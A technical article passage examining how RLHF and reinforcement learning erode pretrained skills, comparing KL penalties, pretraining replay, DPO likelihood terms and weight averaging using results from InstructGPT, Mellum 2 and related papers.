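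Lack of access to the original pretraining data is an obstacle for developers who start from another company's published weights, but there are ways around it. Lambert notes that the term can use a different dataset. Developers could also sample text from the starting model itself, a form of replay long used in research on forgetting. Training on these samples would preserve the starting model's behavior, including its mistakes.

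Neither objection applies to Mellum 2. JetBrains had its own pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens and could have replayed any of it. It also trained on 117 billion tokens to extend the model's context, about 30 times the roughly 4 billion that OpenAI's run may have replayed.

### The KL penalty, judged sufficient and then dropped

Qwen's developers found in 2023 that the KL penalty alone countered the loss of common sense and reading comprehension. A developer who trusted this result would have had little reason to add pretraining text for those skills. But several large reinforcement learning runs have since dropped the KL penalty as well. Kojic and colleagues leave it out because, they say, recent large open systems have converged on doing so, and they cite the reports on Qwen3, OLMo 3 and DAPO. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, read the reports on 13 open-weight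 models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026, and found that four had removed the penalty.

This is compatible with Lambert's observation that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, because Lambert is describing training on human preferences, while Mellum 2 learned from rewards that a program can check. Kojic and colleagues chose such rewards partly to avoid the noise of a trained reward model. A program that checks answers usually has fewer mistakes for a model to exploit, so the penalty is less needed to keep the reward meaningful, though it could still limit drift. Other developers' choices don't show how much their models forgot.

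Memory may have mattered too, though this is an inference. Huang and colleagues point out that PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory. One is the reference model, and dropping the KL penalty frees its memory. The pretraining term uses only the model being trained, so dropping it saves computation but doesn't free a whole model's memory.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a penalty against forgetting worked but still left it out. The paper trains one model to carry out tasks such as customer service, predict how its actions will turn out, and revise them. For some of these roles, the model is only prompted, not trained directly. As training continued, it became worse at following those prompts, and in every run its score eventually collapsed to zero.

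The researchers then added two penalties for divergence from the initial model, computed on the prompts for the two roles at risk. These prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training improved final performance only slightly. The default method therefore omits these penalties, and the researchers stop each run before the damage becomes noticeable.

The researchers report no scores for the penalized runs, so the size of the small gain is unknown. The result fits the evidence that a KL penalty protects a skill when it is applied to prompts that use that skill. Stopping early was a workable alternative here because the forgetting eventually made the score they were tracking collapse. It might not work for a customer-service model that was losing its French, because the training score might not change.

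### Old data in earlier stages

Developers can also use replay to protect old skills before reinforcement learning begins. Kojic and colleagues introduce supervised examples during pretraining, after the first 58% of the tokens. They then extend the context by training on a rebalanced version of the last pretraining mix, together with examples of a model carrying out long tasks. They also include programs with a missing piece to fill in, to preserve the model's ability to complete code in long files.

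The prompts for reinforcement learning were broad as well. For the version of Mellum 2 that answers without visible reasoning, they numbered about 260,000:

| Area | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23% |
| Code | 22% |
| Instruction following | 19% |
| Use of tools | 14% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 13% |
| Knowledge questions | 9% |

An update that made the model worse at mathematics would lower its reward on nearly a quarter of these prompts, and later updates could repair the damage. OpenAI's prompts in 2022 were mostly requests for open-ended writing and brainstorming, so they gave much less protection. Even a broad set of prompts protects only the skills it covers, and translation is not one of the six areas. Kojic and colleagues kept the share of knowledge questions small because too many multiple-choice questions could make the model worse at following instructions.

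Kojic and colleagues don't say that any of this replaced a pretraining term, and InstructGPT is evidence that replaying pretraining text before PPO may not be enough. OpenAI's plain PPO models got worse at reading comprehension and translation even though the supervised stage had included 10% pretraining text.

### New algorithms that came without the term

Soon after InstructGPT, many developers stopped using PPO. According to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, nearly all the latest open models on public leaderboards used either DPO or rejection sampling fine-tuning. In the latter, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model then trains on that answer with the ordinary next-token loss. Meta's Llama 2 also used this method, and its smaller models trained on answers from the 70B chat model. Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's appeal to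 the heavy computation PPO requires to generate and score new answers throughout training.

None of these algorithms rules out a pretraining term, whose gradient can be added to theirs as easily as to PPO's. A likelihood term did in fact return in DPO, with a different purpose. Lambert gives the combined loss, which in simplified notation is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\frac{\mu}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

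where $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred answer. The first part is DPO, and it depends only on how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. Both answers can become less probable while this part improves. Suppose both start with a log-likelihood of −10, the preferred answer has 20 tokens, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | DPO part | Loss per token on the preferred answer |
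|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both answers fall | −12 | −20 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −9 | −17 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

DPO alone gives the last two rows the same loss. The added term favors the last row, where the preferred answer becomes more probable. Like other losses on selected answers, the term protects old skills only where those answers use them.

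The move to DPO should have strengthened the case for replay, because DPO ordinarily learns from a fixed set of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting to training on answers that the model itself samples as it learns. GRPO uses such answers, so leaving the term out of GRPO is easier to defend. Habit most likely explains why the term disappeared as developers switched to new algorithms, since those who adopt a published loss usually start with the terms it contains.

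Software can reinforce that habit. Pan examined seven open-source frameworks in autumn 2026. All seven offered GRPO, and all but TRL offered PPO. At least three frameworks had adopted each of 13 methods published since 2025, which change details such as clipping, sampling and loss averaging. None of the 13 adds a likelihood term on existing text. Every framework lets users switch off the KL penalty, and TRL has it off by default.

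Users of two of the frameworks, verl and slime, requested CHORD, which adds a supervised loss to GRPO. A scheduled cleanup of inactive threads closed the verl request, and the slime request was still open with no reply from a maintainer. This is weak evidence about CHORD's merits, because only 37 of the 1,598 general training methods that Pan counted had been added to any of the seven frameworks. Some packages outside this group, including OpenDILab's and PaddleNLP's, support a loss on extra text. Pan's data also covers only what the frameworks contain. Most of the 13 large models came from developers whose reports describe in-house systems or name no framework, and those systems may include losses that no public framework offers.

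### Tests that would miss the damage

Developers have little reason to fix a drop in performance that they don't measure. Lambert divides the evaluation of these models into three periods. Tests first compared the quality of chat answers, then covered a wider range of skills, and now emphasize hard reasoning and tool use. DROP was in a widely used set of tests during the middle period. Current tests focus on competition mathematics, software engineering and expert-level science questions, where reinforcement learning usually aims to raise scores. JetBrains reports results for Mellum 2 in code, mathematics and reasoning, tool use, knowledge, and safety, and none of these categories would show a drop in translation like the one OpenAI found in 2022.

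Small drops in performance are hard to detect even on the right test. Lambert reports that the developers of OLMo 3 found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their evaluations, with the setup held constant. At 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The largest drop in InternLM2's scores after reinforcement learning was 1.8 points, so on a test this noisy, a developer couldn't tell from such a drop whether the model had forgotten anything. Plain PPO caused a drop of 13 BLEU points in the largest GPT-3 model, which is too large for noise to hide, but a developer would have had to run a translation test to see it.

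Pan screened 7,075 discussion threads in the seven frameworks for 13 kinds of training failure and found 48 reports from users. Forgetting was not one of the 13, so we can't tell from this search whether users had experienced it.

### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

A developer who does measure a loss can reduce it without any old data by averaging the weights of two models:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

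Here $\theta_0$ is the supervised model that RLHF started from, and $\alpha$ sets the share of the RLHF-trained weights. Averaging needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ on a finished model. OpenAI also averaged weights for InstructGPT, but over recent updates within the PPO run, as a running average that doesn't mix the pre-RLHF model back in.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* contains the most direct comparison of averaging with replay. The researchers chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public. They trained it first on conversations with ChatGPT, then on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their main algorithm was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the best answer for each prompt. As the reward rose over ten rounds, translation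 and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell.

The researchers ran each remedy at several strengths and plotted the reward against the benchmark scores. A remedy is better if it gives higher benchmark scores at the same reward.

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Strengths tested |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses an earlier model from the run | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds |
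| Weight penalty | Penalizes changes in the weights, by absolute or squared size | Five values for each kind |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices in place of the full weights | Several matrix sizes |
| Distillation | Penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities | Three values |
| Replay | Adds a next-token loss on pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as alignment data |
| KL penalty, with PPO only | Deducts drift from the reward | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
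| Averaging | Mixes the weights from before and after RLHF | $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 |

The remedies that need no old data all reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Replay was better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. This resembles OpenAI's result for its largest model, where replay restored SQuADv2 fully and translation only in part. A stronger KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but much less efficiently than averaging. The PPO runs collapsed when the KL coefficient was below 0.05, so the comparison leaves out the 0.01 to 0.04 range that OpenAI, Qwen and InternLM2 used.

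The researchers suggest that replay did poorly because it covered so little of the pretraining data. They put the share at about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but their token counts imply 0.13% (four times 400 million tokens, or 1.6 billion, out of 1.2 trillion). Low coverage is also an incomplete explanation, because a random sample contains each kind of text in roughly the same proportion as the full corpus. If 1% of the corpus is French, about 1% of the sample is too, or 16 million tokens. The problem is more likely that French makes up only 1% of the loss, which a larger random sample would not change.

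The comparison also did not test PPO-ptx, because replay accompanied supervised training on stored answers rather than PPO updates on fresh ones. The researchers ran rejection sampling to the end, collected the best answers along the way, and then trained the starting model again on this fixed collection with a remedy such as replay added. Chen and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of answers can cause far more forgetting than resampling, so replay may have had more forgetting to prevent here than it would in PPO. The researchers also strengthened replay only by adding more text, never by raising its weight, whereas OpenAI multiplied its pretraining gradient by 27.8. The experiment shows that averaging is a strong alternative that needs little computation, but not that it would beat a well-tuned pretraining term. In 2026, *Forgetting in Language Models* found that replay greatly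 reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, so its weak result here on two of the three kinds of test may not hold elsewhere.

### Why averaging can do better than a compromise

In the two-parameter toy model, averaging offers no advantage over a stronger KL penalty. Plain training moves the shared weight and the prompt-specific weight from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Averaging the two endpoints gives (0.5, 0.5), where "yes" has a probability of 0.73 on the training prompt and 0.62 on the other text. Using a KL coefficient of 1 or stopping early leads to the same point. Only training with the pretraining term reaches (0, 2), the solution that doesn't damage the other text. The advantage of averaging in large networks must therefore come from something the toy model lacks.

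*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* proposes that it draws on a greater variety of features, meaning the patterns a network uses to make its predictions. In the paper's simplified classifier, two models each rely on $n$ weak features, of which they share $n_o$, and any feature fails with probability $p$. Let $\xi$ be the average change in accuracy when the averaged model replaces each model on its own task. The difference in $\xi$ between very similar tasks and unrelated ones is

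$$\xi_{\text{similar}}-\xi_{\text{unrelated}}=F_p\left(a\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right)-F_p(a)\ \ge 0,\qquad a=(1-p)\sqrt{n}$$

where $F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function and so never falls as its argument rises. With 100 features per model, the second argument is $10(1-p)$. The first is $14.1(1-p)$ if the models share no features, $11.5(1-p)$ if they share half, and $10(1-p)$ if they share all of them. Averaging thus helps most when the tasks are alike but the models solve them with different features, because different features are less likely to fail together.

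The researchers argue that chat and translation are most alike in a network's early layers, which handle basics such as word meaning. They tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, whereas a plain compromise between two models would have lowered the reward. Because the same effect appeared with DPO and PPO, it is more convincing than the theory, which uses a single-layer classifier with binary features.

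This led to a refined method with a separate $\alpha$ for each of the three blocks. It chooses the values by how well the averaged model predicts high-reward answers from the RLHF-trained model, so it needs no data on the old skills. Such data can even be misleading, since a different merging method tuned on reading comprehension could hardly preserve common sense.

They also applied the refined method to two public 7B chat models trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers:

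| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains are small. Without the scores from before DPO, readers can't tell how much of the alignment tax was removed by averaging. The researchers acknowledge that some of it remains.

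They recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2 for general use and report that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. In the formula as printed, this value gives the RLHF-trained weights a share of only one fifth. Such a mixture would probably not keep nearly all the reward, so the recommended value may refer to the share of the older model. A developer can check by testing both 0.2 and 0.8 on the finished model.
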